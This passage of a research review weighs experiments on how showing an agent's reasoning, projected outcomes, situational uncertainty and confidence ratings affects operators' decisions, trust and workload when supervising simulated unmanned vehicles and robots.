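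The decision had also become harder. Operators now had to compare two sets of hazards, instead of mainly working out whether a hazard had cleared. When the agent gave no reason, they took about 11 seconds to decide, up from about 8. Because the researchers changed both the operators' knowledge and the difficulty of the choice, the comparison doesn't show which change made the reasoning less useful. If the change in knowledge was responsible, an agent's reasons are most useful to the operators who know least about the situation. If the difficulty was responsible, a list of weighted hazards may be too little help with a complicated comparison.

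There is no single baseline for measuring what more detail adds. In two experiments with the same simulated convoy, adding a reason raised the correct rejection rate by 35 percentage points in one and by 2 in the other. Operators who saw the reasons in the second experiment still got about a quarter of their decisions wrong, so a forecast or confidence rating would have had much more room to improve decisions there than in the first.

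The convoy experiments also qualify the reviews' findings. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate, but they excluded technical reports like the one by Wright and colleagues. Even if they had included it, comparing only the fullest display with the barest would have missed the loss in the first experiment, because operators with the fullest display made slightly fewer wrongful acceptances than those given no reason.

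### Whether the extra detail was ambiguous or excessive

Before the experiments, Wright and colleagues predicted that too much transparency would overload operators. Afterwards they put more weight on the explanation that the time of the report was ambiguous and so encouraged people to defer to the agent. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016), a dissertation on the same two experiments, also gives this explanation. The researchers had told participants what the time meant, but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of a sniper might mean that the sniper has probably left, or only that nobody has looked since.

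Overload does not explain the results of the first experiment well. The added detail, the time of the report, was only a few characters long. Operators had 15 seconds to acknowledge a message, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they had time to read it. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. People who saw the time of the report also rated their time pressure and frustration lower than people who saw only the reason, and they did better on questions about their surroundings. The differences in time pressure and frustration would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that Wright and colleagues applied, but overload should have raised both ratings.

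The second experiment is a fairer test of overload because its messages were much longer. Operators with the fullest display made fewer wrongful acceptances than their counterparts in the first experiment (1.50 compared with 2.65), although Wright and colleagues had predicted more. They made 0.6 more than operators shown only the agent's reasoning, which is a smaller increase than in the first experiment. However, the interval runs from 0.3 fewer to 1.5 more, so the increase could be almost as large as the first experiment's.

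Two other results from the second experiment give some support to the overload explanation. Operators with the fullest display spotted significantly fewer targets on the camera feeds than the other groups, so the longer messages may have taken attention from that task. People with less working memory also accepted more wrong recommendations, which Wright and colleagues take as a sign of overload. But if the fullest display was the one that overloaded people, the effect of working memory should have depended on the display, and that interaction was not significant.

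The spread of the scores is some evidence that the time of the report was ambiguous. If people had to guess what it meant, some would have guessed well and others badly. In the first experiment, 12 people made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them were among the 20 who saw the time. In the second, three of the four people with perfect scores had seen it. Yet in both experiments, most of the people who saw a reason and still accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations had also seen the time. It would have helped only those who thought to compare the report's age with a later message from the commander, which was a good way to spot outdated advice. These numbers are small, but they are hard to explain if the display was simply too full for everyone.

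However, people don't seem to have felt confused. In the first experiment's survey, which asked whether the display was confusing, those who saw the time rated usability about 5 points higher (on a scale from 8 to 56) than those who saw only the reason. They also rated their trust about 7 points higher (on a scale from 12 to 84).

These ratings suggest a third explanation, that seeing the time reassured operators. A recommendation based on a report from an hour ago looks well founded, even if the commander has since said that the road is clear. In both experiments, adding the time made operators more inclined to accept advice, whether good or bad, which would be a form of agreement bias. This explanation fits the decisions and the ratings better than overload does. Ambiguity could also have played a part, since people who don't know how to use a detail may still be impressed by it.

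Wright and colleagues' design can't show why adding the time of the report did harm, because it didn't vary the time's ambiguity and the message's length separately. If an irrelevant number of the same length did as much harm, clutter would be the likely cause. If operators recovered once they were told to compare the time with the commander's messages, their recovery would suggest that ambiguity was the cause. If the time reassured operators, wrongful acceptances should be most common when the report was recent.

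### When the agent is a learning system

The researchers scripted RoboLeader, so its stated reason always matched its advice. An operator who knew that the hazard had cleared could therefore safely conclude that the advice was out of date. With agents built on neural networks, the stated reason may not match the advice so reliably. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that such agents are hard to interpret. A language model can also produce a plausible rationale that doesn't reflect how it arrived at its answer. An operator could then find nothing wrong with the reason and accept a wrong recommendation.

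Rajabiyazdi tested a machine-learning decision aid with 24 people, who used it to decide when equipment needed maintenance. The experiment found no evidence that showing the rationale for the system's output improved how people relied on it or how effective they were. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A gain as large as the one in the first convoy experiment would have been easier to detect, but that gain depended on operators having a commander's message to check the agent's reason against.

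## Adding projected outcomes to the reasoning

A projected outcome is the agent's forecast of what a plan will lead to. An operator who already sees the agent's reasoning has less to gain from the forecast if they could have worked it out from that reasoning.

Suppose a display shows that a route uses 9 units of energy per stage and has four stages left. A forecast that the rest of the route will use 36 units only saves the operator a multiplication. It may still be worth showing, because busy people skip arithmetic or get it wrong, but an operator who had already done the calculation would learn nothing from it.

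Other forecasts depend on facts that the reasoning leaves out. An agent might explain that it chose a boat for its sensors, then predict that the boat will arrive with 8% of its fuel. The operator can't get that figure from the explanation. If the commander wants the boat to stay on patrol afterwards, the forecast lets the operator see that it may not have enough fuel.

A forecast may not help the operator catch mistakes, even when it adds new information, because it usually rests on the same assumptions about the world as the recommendation. An agent with no information about a storm will recommend the boat and predict that it will arrive on time. If that forecast reassures the operator, they could become more likely to accept the bad plan. Forecasts should be more useful when the agent is right about a plan's consequences but wrong about what the commander wants, since the operator can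 then compare the predicted result with the real goal.

### The IMPACT experiment

Stowers and colleagues ran the most direct test of what forecasts add to reasoning. Their experiment was part of IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense to develop agents that help one person manage several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The participants were students who could only choose between a simulated agent's two plans. The project's interfaces for trained personnel also let operators change the agent's constraints and request more of its rationale.

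The 53 students defended a base with two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. They completed three blocks of eight missions, one block with each display. The agent's preferred plan was right in five of every eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have scored 62.5%. The agent made mistakes because it lacked information, such as a change in the commander's intent.

The first display showed the plan and the reasoning, the next added projections, and the last added uncertainty. The projections included scores for both plans on the four factors the agent had weighted.

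Those scores gave operators information they could not get from the weights. If a message from the commander made fuel the priority instead of time, the weights would show that the agent's priorities were out of date, but not whether Plan B would use less fuel. Projected scores for both plans would show that. The written forecasts added much less, because operators could guess them from the reasoning.

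Participants made significantly more correct decisions overall with reasoning and projections than with reasoning alone (*p* < .05), and they made the most when the display also included uncertainty. Hit and correct rejection rates were both significantly higher with this full display than with reasoning alone. Sensitivity (d′) rises whenever both rates rise, so the full display seems to have made people better at judging the advice, rather than just more willing to accept or reject it.

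However, the comparisons of hit and correct-rejection rates leave out the middle display. They show that projections and uncertainty together improved both rates, but not how much each contributed. Total scores were highest with the full display, but that doesn't establish that uncertainty brought a significant gain of its own. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, which summarises the experiment, also reports that performance was highest with the full display and gives no separate test of adding uncertainty.

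A rise in total correct decisions also doesn't show which kind of decision the projections improved. If operators made half a correct decision more per block with projections, their hit rate could be 10 points higher (half a mission out of five) or their correct rejection rate could be about 17 points higher (half a mission out of three). The difference would matter a lot to a designer who is mainly worried about bad advice.

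The experiment's estimates for bad advice were also not very precise. Each person received only three wrong recommendations with each display, so 53 people made 159 such decisions per display. If people got about 70% of them right and the decisions were independent, the difference between two displays would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or loss from the last step.

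Despite this improvement, participants took significantly longer to decide with the full display than with reasoning alone, although the 2018 summary doesn't give the increase in seconds. Mercado and colleagues had found no such slowdown in the earlier version of the task. Stowers and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra reading, which seems likely. Workload ratings did not differ significantly.

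People made the most correct decisions, on average, with the full display, which added uncertainty, but Bhaskara reports that they rated it the least usable. Usability ratings and trust in the agent's suggestions were both highest for the display with reasoning and projections. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) likewise found across two studies that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the interface included uncertainty.

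### What the 2017 review could not include

Bhaskara's conclusion that projections and uncertainty did not reliably improve on reasoning predates these fuller results. The review could draw only on the early conference paper, which lacked statistics for hit rates and did not report correct rejection rates. Its conclusion about projections therefore rested mostly on missing data, and the later results favour including projections.

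A follow-up to the IMPACT experiment, with 26 participants in the analysis, found no difference in performance between reasoning alone and the full display. It didn't reproduce the first experiment's gain, but this is weak evidence that the full display has no benefit. Even if everyone used both displays, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.57 standard deviations or larger. By Lakens's figures, ruling out an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 35 people.

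The follow-up's result also reflects the combined effect of projections and uncertainty information. If projections helped a little and uncertainty information made decisions worse, the full display could lead to about the same result as reasoning alone. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since its total scores were highest with both, but it doesn't rule it out.

A later journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), reports better decisions and slower responses with more transparency. But its abstract describes different displays: the basic plan, the plan with reasoning, and the plan with reasoning and uncertainty. It's unclear whether this is the same experiment described more simply or a separate one. None of the displays it describes adds only projections, so the comparison can't show what projections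 contribute.

### Awareness of what a robot is doing

Forecasts might also help an operator who only monitors an agent. Selkowitz and colleagues tested this with the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot decides for itself whether to move on, go around an obstacle or take cover, and predicts how its choice will affect its resources. Each participant used all four displays, in varying order.

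The projections included an icon for the predicted outcome, with one, two or three red blocks showing how severely the action would drain the robot's resources. The reasoning display did not include this information. It showed only the robot's main reason for acting, such as saving time or resources. An operator might know that the robot was taking a detour to save fuel, for example, but not how much fuel the detour would take.

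Participants answered questions about the robot's current status, its reasons and what would happen next. Their performance on the status questions did not differ between conditions. They did better on questions about the future when shown projections than when shown reasoning alone or status alone, but this may show only that they had read the projections.

People gave better answers to questions about the robot's reasons when the display included projections than when it showed only the reasoning, even though the reasoning was the same in both cases. Perhaps seeing an action's predicted consequences makes the reason for it easier to understand. For example, avoiding a hill to save fuel makes more sense to someone who can see the predicted fuel use.

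However, people using the projections display did not score significantly higher on these questions than people using the display with status alone, which showed the least about the robot's reasons. Adding the reasoning by itself did not significantly improve people's understanding of it either. Part of the apparent benefit of projections may therefore reflect unusually low scores with the reasoning display. The effects were also modest. The 2018 summary gives effect sizes of 0.061 and 0.066, so the choice of display accounted for about 6% or 7% of the variation in scores.

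Adding uncertainty did not further improve awareness. Awareness scores with the full display fell between those for the display with projections and those for the simpler displays, and did not differ significantly from either. These results are not evidence that too much information can be harmful, as Bhaskara suggests. Trust was significantly higher with projections than with the two simpler displays, then declined slightly, but not significantly, when the display added uncertainty.

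Selkowitz and colleagues found no difference in workload. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), a journal article that appears to cover the same experiment, reports that participants found no display more usable than the others.

### An earlier test with different questions

A year before that experiment, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found no such benefit with a simpler version of the robot's display. The study divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw icons for the robot's current condition, covering its battery, mechanics, communications and perception. The second also saw coloured zones for hazards and advantages in the surroundings, such as enemy shelling or smooth ground, which served as the reasoning. The third group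 saw all of this, plus icons predicting the robot's condition at the end of the route and shading that showed which zones were uncertain.

The relevant comparison, between the last two groups, showed no overall difference in awareness (*p* = .978). However, none of the eight awareness questions was about what would happen next. Participants had to report things like which resources were currently in good condition, how many hazard zones were visible, or what hazard the robot had last passed through. The forecast could therefore have helped people anticipate the robot's condition without improving their answers.

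The overall test also left out two of the eight questions for statistical reasons, including the one with the largest gap between the groups. On that question, about which resources had last been reduced, people shown projections and uncertainty averaged 76%, while people not shown them averaged 87%. The 95% confidence interval for this 11-point difference, calculated from the published averages, is about 4 to 18 percentage points.

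One bad result among eight questions could be due to chance, although this one would remain statistically significant after a simple correction for the number of questions. The cause may be that the display had two sets of nearly identical icons, one for the robot's present condition and one for its predicted condition. Someone trying to remember which resource had gone down might confuse a real drop with a predicted one. If so, the problem was how the display presented the forecast, and separating the two sets more clearly might avoid it.

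With 15 people in each group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference on any one question smaller than about one standard deviation. Boyce and colleagues also added projections and uncertainty information at the same time, so neither the lack of an overall difference nor the possible loss can be attributed to either one alone.

### Predicted fuel use in route planning

The route-planning experiments by Wright and colleagues don't show that a forecast can make performance worse, although they are the main evidence for that claim.

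Each experiment divided 60 people into three groups. The first group saw routes coloured by difficulty, the second also saw exactly how much of the robot's resources each route would use, and the third saw all of this plus a forecast for the whole mission. In the first experiment, everyone finished with enough energy, so there was little room for the forecast to help. In the second, the soldiers' robot also had to finish with at least 10 units of battery and 10 of fuel.

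| Second experiment | Colours | Colours and costs | Colours, costs and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fuel used | 88.7 | 85.5 | 87.6 |
| Average battery used | 86.3 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| People who finished short of fuel (of 20) | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| People who finished short of battery (of 20) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total time spent deciding (seconds) | 92 | 158 | 183 |

Bhaskara's review states that people with the forecast used significantly more fuel than people who saw only the costs, and that the forecast may therefore have hindered them. But Wright and colleagues do not report a test of that difference. The display's overall effect on fuel narrowly missed significance (*p* = .053), and the one clear difference was between colours alone and colours with costs. The method that reproduces their other two comparisons gives a *p* of about .11 for the missing one. The forecast group used 2.2 more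 units of fuel, with an interval from about 0.5 fewer to 4.8 more.

Fuel use is a doubtful measure of performance here because participants were told to arrive quickly with a minimum reserve, and they gained nothing by finishing with more fuel than necessary. The forecast group did best at meeting the reserve requirement. Two of them finished short of fuel and one short of battery, compared with three and two of those who saw the costs without the forecast. These numbers are far too small to show that the forecast helped, but if anything they suggest it did no harm.

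A forecast could explain how people used more fuel but ran out less often. Someone who can see how much fuel the whole mission will take can choose a faster route that uses more, as long as the total stays within the limit. Wright and colleagues don't report how long the missions took, so we can't check whether people used the extra fuel to go faster.

The forecast in these experiments was unlikely to help, though, because it extrapolated from figures already on the screen and assumed that the operator would keep choosing routes with the same costs. The operator could have done the same calculation, and the assumption would fail as soon as the next set of routes was different. Most participants did not consider the forecast useful. In the second experiment, those who had it took longest over the first two decisions, then about as long as people without it. Wright and colleagues think these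 participants had decided to ignore it, and add that the training may not have explained well enough how to use it.

### The purpose of a move

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe and colleagues, includes a robot-navigation experiment in which a fuller display added the purpose of each move. This is probably the experiment in *Robot Transparency and Team Orientation Effects on Human–Robot Teaming* by Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020). They had a ground robot send text messages to a remote supervisor, and varied how much the messages explained. Some messages also described the robot and the supervisor as a team, using "we".

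Guznov and colleagues found "both benefits and limitations" of greater transparency. The team language did not help and may have done some harm. The study is weak evidence about forecasts regardless of its individual results, because stating a purpose is different from projecting an outcome. For example, a robot that reports turning left to reach the exit tells its supervisor its goal but doesn't predict whether it will get there, how long it will take or what resources it will use.

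### Why some forecasts helped

The four main experiments differ in how much new information their forecasts contained and in whether the operator's task gave any use for it.

| Experiment | What the forecast showed | Could operators infer it from the reasoning? | What the researchers measured | Result of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stowers and colleagues | How each plan would do on four factors | Mostly not | Choices between two plans | More correct decisions |
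| Selkowitz and colleagues | What the robot's action would cost | No | Answers about the robot's reasons and future | Better answers than with reasoning alone |
| Boyce and colleagues (with uncertainty) | The robot's condition at the end | No | Answers about the present and past | No overall difference |
| Wright and colleagues | Total resource use if costs stayed the same | Yes | Resources used and missions completed | No clear difference |

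The gains came where the forecast gave people new information relevant to their task. In the experiment by Boyce and colleagues, the forecast was new, but participants didn't need it to answer the questions. Operators in the route-planning experiments had a relevant forecast but already had the figures used to calculate it. The forecast in the IMPACT experiment also had the advantage of covering both plans. An operator who doubts the recommended plan still has to decide whether the alternative is better, and the agent's reasons for preferring Plan A may not help much with that.

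This explanation fits the results, but so does a difference in study design. The two experiments that found gains had the same people use every display, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. The two that found no clear difference compared separate groups of 15 or 20 people. If forecasts brought a moderate benefit in all four experiments, we would expect roughly this pattern.

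The IMPACT follow-up is hard to reconcile with the first explanation and fits the second better. If new and relevant forecasts were enough to produce a gain, the full display should have produced one again. The smaller sample may explain why it did not, although the added uncertainty could also have interfered. Forecasts like those in the IMPACT experiment seem more likely than not to help people choose between plans, but the evidence comes largely from one experiment with 53 students.

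A better test would keep the IMPACT task and vary only the forecast. One group of operators would see projected scores for both plans, another would see scores for the recommended plan alone, and a third would see only predictions that follow directly from the stated reasons. If forecasts help by providing new information, the third group's predictions should add little, even with a large sample. If all three forecasts helped about equally, the more likely cause would be that they save operators some mental work.

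## Adding uncertainty about the situation

An agent planning a search by boat may not know how much fog will slow the boat, so one display in Mercado and colleagues' vehicle-planning experiment included the line "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". This is situational uncertainty, a statement that the agent doesn't know a fact its plan relies on.

The line reports a gap in what the agent knows about the situation. It doesn't predict when the boat will arrive, as a forecast would, or estimate the chance that the recommendation is right, as confidence information would. An agent can be unsure of the facts and still have good reason to be confident in its advice. For example, if both plans sent the same type of boat the same distance through the same fog, the fog would slow both equally and wouldn't affect the choice. An agent with no particular gap to report might still have little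 confidence if the two plans were so close that small errors in its estimates could change which one ranked higher.

An agent that lacks a fact usually has to assume something in order to plan. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent should tell the operator both what information is missing and what it has assumed. The messages in the IMPACT experiment did both, while the line about fog mentions only the missing information. An assumption is easier to check because the operator can compare it directly with what they know.

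### The experiment by Mercado and colleagues

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* provides the best evidence that uncertainty information helps people who can already see an agent's reasoning. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays, choosing between the simulated agent's Plan A and Plan B. As in the IMPACT experiment, the agent's first choice was right in five of the eight missions and wrong when it lacked outside information.

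The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a "sprocket", a kind of pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third marked uncertainty with a transparent wedge in the sprocket, a transparent vehicle icon and a bulleted line of text like the one about fog.

The hit and correct rejection rates below come from Bhaskara, who gives the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one. The other rows are calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

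| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection rate | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′), estimated | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Response bias (c), estimated | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The hit rate leveled off after the reasoning was added, but the uncertainty information raised the correct rejection rate by 14 points, slightly more than the 12 points from the reasoning. Adding the uncertainty information raised accuracy by about 6.5 points with this agent, but the same changes in the two rates would raise it by only 2.6 points with an agent that was right 95% of the time.

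The changes are fairly small when counted in missions. For every ten people, the uncertainty information led to about one more correct acceptance out of 50 good recommendations and about four more correct rejections out of 30 bad ones.

It is also not entirely clear whether the last step made a statistically significant difference. Bhaskara writes that it did for correct rejections but not for hits. But Stowers and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, report significant differences only between each of the fuller displays and the plan alone. They say that both rates were highest with the third display, but not whether it was significantly better than the second.

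The two accounts don't contradict each other, and Bhaskara's is plausible. If all the decisions were independent, a 14-point difference would be significant with about 25 participants. But as in the IMPACT experiment, each person faced only three wrong recommendations per display, so the size of the benefit is hard to estimate precisely.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or in workload, which they measured with ratings and objective data. They contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but slowed people down and increased their workload.

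The questionnaire measured trust in the agent's analysis of information separately from trust in its suggestions. Trust in the analysis did not differ between displays, which the researchers had expected because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the suggestions was higher with the third display than with the first. The sources disagree about whether it was also higher than with the reasoning alone. Stowers and colleagues indicate that it was, while Bhaskara's review reports no significant difference in its detailed account of the results but does report one in its summary.

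People who could see when the agent was unsure trusted its suggestions more, yet they also rejected more of its bad advice. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) suggests that showing uncertainty may lead people to trust the agent's ability to recognise its own limits. They could then rely on it more in general while being more careful in the cases it flags.

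### What the third display added

Bhaskara and the 2018 paper differ on whether the third display added only uncertainty or also forecasts. If it included forecasts, the forecasts could account for some of the 14 points.

The description of the display supports the narrower reading. The transparent wedge, the transparent icon and the line about fog all mark something as unknown, and none predicts what will happen. The IMPACT display, by contrast, included easily recognisable forecasts, such as which vehicle would arrive first.

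The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels. SAT Level 3 covers both predictions and uncertainty, so a researcher who adds only uncertainty can still say the display includes Level 3. The line about fog also concerns the future, in the sense that the boat hasn't set out yet. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that found studies had interpreted the levels differently and suggested this might explain some of their conflicting results.

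The 14-point gain is probably due to uncertainty information, but the measurement isn't as clean as Bhaskara's review presents it. Stowers and colleagues write that the experiment examined uncertainty only as part of Level 3 and not on its own, so the role of uncertainty in people's decisions remained unclear. They designed the IMPACT experiment partly to fill this gap. Their view deserves weight because some of them had worked on both experiments.

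The experiment also can't show which of the three markings mattered. People might have read the sentence and ignored the graphics, or noticed a faded icon and then read the sentence to find out why. Stowers and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with usability, since both interfaces showed uncertainty in text and graphics and they did not analyse the formats separately.

### Whether a stated doubt shows operators where to check

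According to Bhaskara, the gain occurred because uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the agent's recommendation. This could have happened in at least two ways.

First, a stated doubt shows the operator where to check. A plan for several vehicles depends on many facts, and a busy operator can't verify them all. If the display lists the effect of fog on speed as unknown, the operator can look for evidence about the boat's speed, such as a patrol report that the fog is lifting. That evidence may favour either the plan or Plan B, so stating the doubt should help people accept good advice as well as reject bad advice.

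The second is that any mention of uncertainty works as a general warning, making people more reluctant to accept the agent's advice but no better at telling which advice is bad. Correct rejections would then rise and hits would fall.

Mercado and colleagues' results fit the first explanation much better. If sensitivity had stayed where it was with the reasoning alone, the rise in correct rejections to 81% would have come with a fall in hits to about 75%. Instead, hits rose slightly, to 89%. People became a little less inclined to accept advice overall, but most of the change was in their ability to judge it.

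The IMPACT experiment offers some further support, because both hits and correct rejections were higher with the full display than with the reasoning alone. A general warning should have lowered hits, unless the projections more than offset that effect. Checking could have raised hits, because an operator who doubts a good plan can look into the doubtful point and be reassured.

Stowers and colleagues also report that operators relied more on key parts of the interface, even though usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty. We might expect this if operators were using the display to check the plan, but it doesn't show that they were checking the particular fact in doubt. Tracking their eye movements after they read an uncertainty message would test this more directly.

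The checking explanation might also explain the lack of further benefit in Selkowitz and colleagues' squad robot experiment. Participants saw faded blocks for possible extra resource use and wider, fainter areas around hazards whose location was uncertain. They had no recommendation to accept or reject, so they had no decision to make when they doubted the robot's information.

### When the doubt is about the wrong thing

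The argument has a gap because an agent can state doubts only about things it knows it doesn't know. In both vehicle-planning experiments, the agent was wrong because it had never received some of the information it needed. Suppose the commander now cares more about saving fuel than about speed, and the agent hasn't been told. It may report uncertainty about the effect of fog but none about the commander's priorities. An operator who acts on that report will check the fog, find nothing wrong and perhaps accept the bad plan with more confidence than before.

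This makes the improvement in correct rejections somewhat puzzling. Perhaps the doubts often happened to concern the facts that made the plans wrong. Or perhaps any stated doubt made people reread all the intelligence messages, where they then noticed the real problem. That would be more than a general warning, because rereading would improve people's judgement as well as their caution. But the benefit would come from extra care in general rather than from checking a particular fact. Response times did not increase in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, which counts somewhat against this second explanation, since rereading takes time. Response times did increase with the full IMPACT display, although the extra text on that display could account for the delay.

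Comparing two kinds of mission would help separate these explanations. In one, the stated doubt would concern the fact that decides between the plans, and in the other it would concern something harmless. If people reject more bad plans only in the first kind, they are checking the point they were shown. If they improve equally in both, the message is probably just making them more careful.

Researchers who script an agent's uncertainties know which of its recommendations are wrong. If the uncertainties appear more often or sound more serious with bad recommendations, participants can learn to use them as a hint without checking anything. Outside the laboratory, the uncertainties an agent reports may match its mistakes much less closely. It might report so many harmless ones that operators stop reading them, or none when it is most badly mistaken.

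### Fighter pilots and drivers

The 2018 paper cites a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues as further evidence that showing uncertainty helps. Fighter pilots had to classify targets under three conditions. In the first, they had only text about the object. In the second, an automated aid also suggested what kind of object it was. In the third, they could also see a graph of the sensor values the aid had used, alongside uncertain values from past observations. Pilots could then check the suggestion by comparing the object's readings with the past values.

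With the third display, the pilots classified the most targets correctly and trusted the aid most. They reported a slightly higher workload and were no more confident in their decisions than with the other displays. According to the 2018 paper, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved performance and trust, but took more time and increased workload.

Neither the gain nor the extra time can be attributed to uncertainty alone, because no display showed the aid's reasoning without the uncertainty. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes the third display simply as the aid's decision and its reasoning, and notes that it contained far more information than the other two. On Bhaskara's scale, the experiment skips from low transparency to something like high. The gain could therefore be the familiar benefit of showing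 the aid's reasoning.

The pilots took longer with both displays that included the aid than with the text alone, so some of the delay came with the suggestion itself, before any uncertainty was shown. The extra workload is more clearly linked to the third display, though the cause could be the amount of information rather than the kind. The pilots thought they would make better and faster decisions after more training with the aid.

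The experiment is still useful because its participants were pilots, while the IMPACT participants were students. It at least shows that people with relevant experience can do well with a display that includes uncertain data.

*Automation Transparency*, a driving-simulator study, found a drawback that is easier to attribute to the uncertainty display. Telling people how uncertain the automated system was helped them calibrate their trust, and they adjusted their behaviour to different levels of uncertainty. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks during the drive.

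This is a different use of uncertainty from the line about fog. A driver who sees that the system has become less certain learns when to pay attention, but not necessarily which fact to check. The driver also has no recommended plan to accept or reject. The added workload matters for operators who have to watch camera feeds or answer messages while they supervise an agent. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, people could give the decision most of their attention once the mission arrived, which may be one reason the uncertainty information seemed to have no downside.

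### What newer experiments could add

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), a more recent study of unmanned vehicles, uses many more missions. In its first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions, choosing the better of two vehicles for each one. The study compares low and high transparency with a display that lets people choose what to see, so it is evidence about how much to show in general, not about what showing uncertainty adds to showing an agent's reasoning.

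Its long series of missions would suit that question well, though. With three wrong recommendations per display, a person's correct rejection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which makes individual scores very noisy. A gain of 14 points would be much easier to detect with 30 wrong recommendations, and researchers could vary what the stated doubts were about.

The experiment might also need more participants. The researchers calculated that 73 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, the size they expected based on their earlier comparisons of high and low transparency. If adding uncertainty to the reasoning had half that effect, detecting it with the same probability would require nearly 300 people.

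Each mission in the 2025 experiment came with a written statement that had no bearing on which vehicle was better. To test whether an agent's stated doubts guide what operators check, researchers would need to change the task so that operators can get relevant information the agent lacks. An operator who looked for the missing fact would then have a chance of finding it.

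## Adding the agent's confidence in its advice

Confidence information is a single number, the agent's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. Unlike the note about fog, it doesn't show the operator which part of the plan is weak.

An operator can use a confidence rating without knowing how the agent arrived at it, much as people use a 70% chance of rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A low rating suggests that the advice is worth checking. The operator can also weigh the rating against the harm a mistake would do. If wrongly accepting a plan is twice as bad as wrongly rejecting one, an operator with no other information should accept only advice that is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

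This works only if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the recommendations the agent rates at 80% are correct. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a card game with a perfectly calibrated AI. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile after seeing the AI's confidence that it would be red. For each confidence level there were two piles, one with more red cards than the AI's figure implied and one with correspondingly fewer. The rating was right on average but wrong for each pile, and players had information about more of the cards than the AI did. An operator who has read an intelligence report the agent never received is in a similar position.

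To be useful, confidence ratings have to be calibrated, and they also have to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right 75% of the time and rates every recommendation at 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help operators tell good advice from bad.

### An experiment with two levels of confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) is the most direct test of showing an agent's confidence alongside its reasoning. In the study, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A scripted agent, the Recommender, proposed one vehicle as Plan A and left the other as Plan B. The better choice depended on when each vehicle would arrive, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could spot it, on how much each of these mattered for the mission, and on conditions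 such as rain along the route. Students had 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the agent had been right.

The agent was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a condition on the route or miscalculated that condition's effect, and students could find the mistake using information on the screen. In the IMPACT experiment and its predecessor, the agent was wrong because it lacked outside information.

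Everyone completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The simple display showed the plan and how heavily the agent weighted the three factors. The fuller display also showed how the agent calculated each vehicle's scores, including the projected impact of conditions on the route. The fuller display roughly matches high transparency on Bhaskara's scale, since it combines reasoning with projected outcomes.

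For 67 of the students, the agent also described itself as "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told these students that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and these figures matched the agent's accuracy. In each set of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones. The other 64 students saw no confidence labels.

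| | Simple display | Simple display with ratings | Fuller display | Fuller display with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 85% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 72% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 82% | 83% | 87% | 87% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 1.83 | 2.18 | 2.13 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

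The fuller display helped students recognise good advice but hardly affected how often they caught bad advice. The confidence ratings had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, or on workload, trust or usability. Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, so they had plenty of room to improve.

This null result is better evidence of a plateau than most in this field. With the fuller display, the 95% confidence interval for the ratings' effect, calculated from the published averages, is about 3 percentage points either way for hits and 7 for correct rejections. These intervals rule out a gain as large as the 14 points that Mercado and colleagues found for uncertainty information. If the smallest effect worth caring about is five points, the hit rates pass an equivalence test, but the correct rejection rates narrowly fail it.

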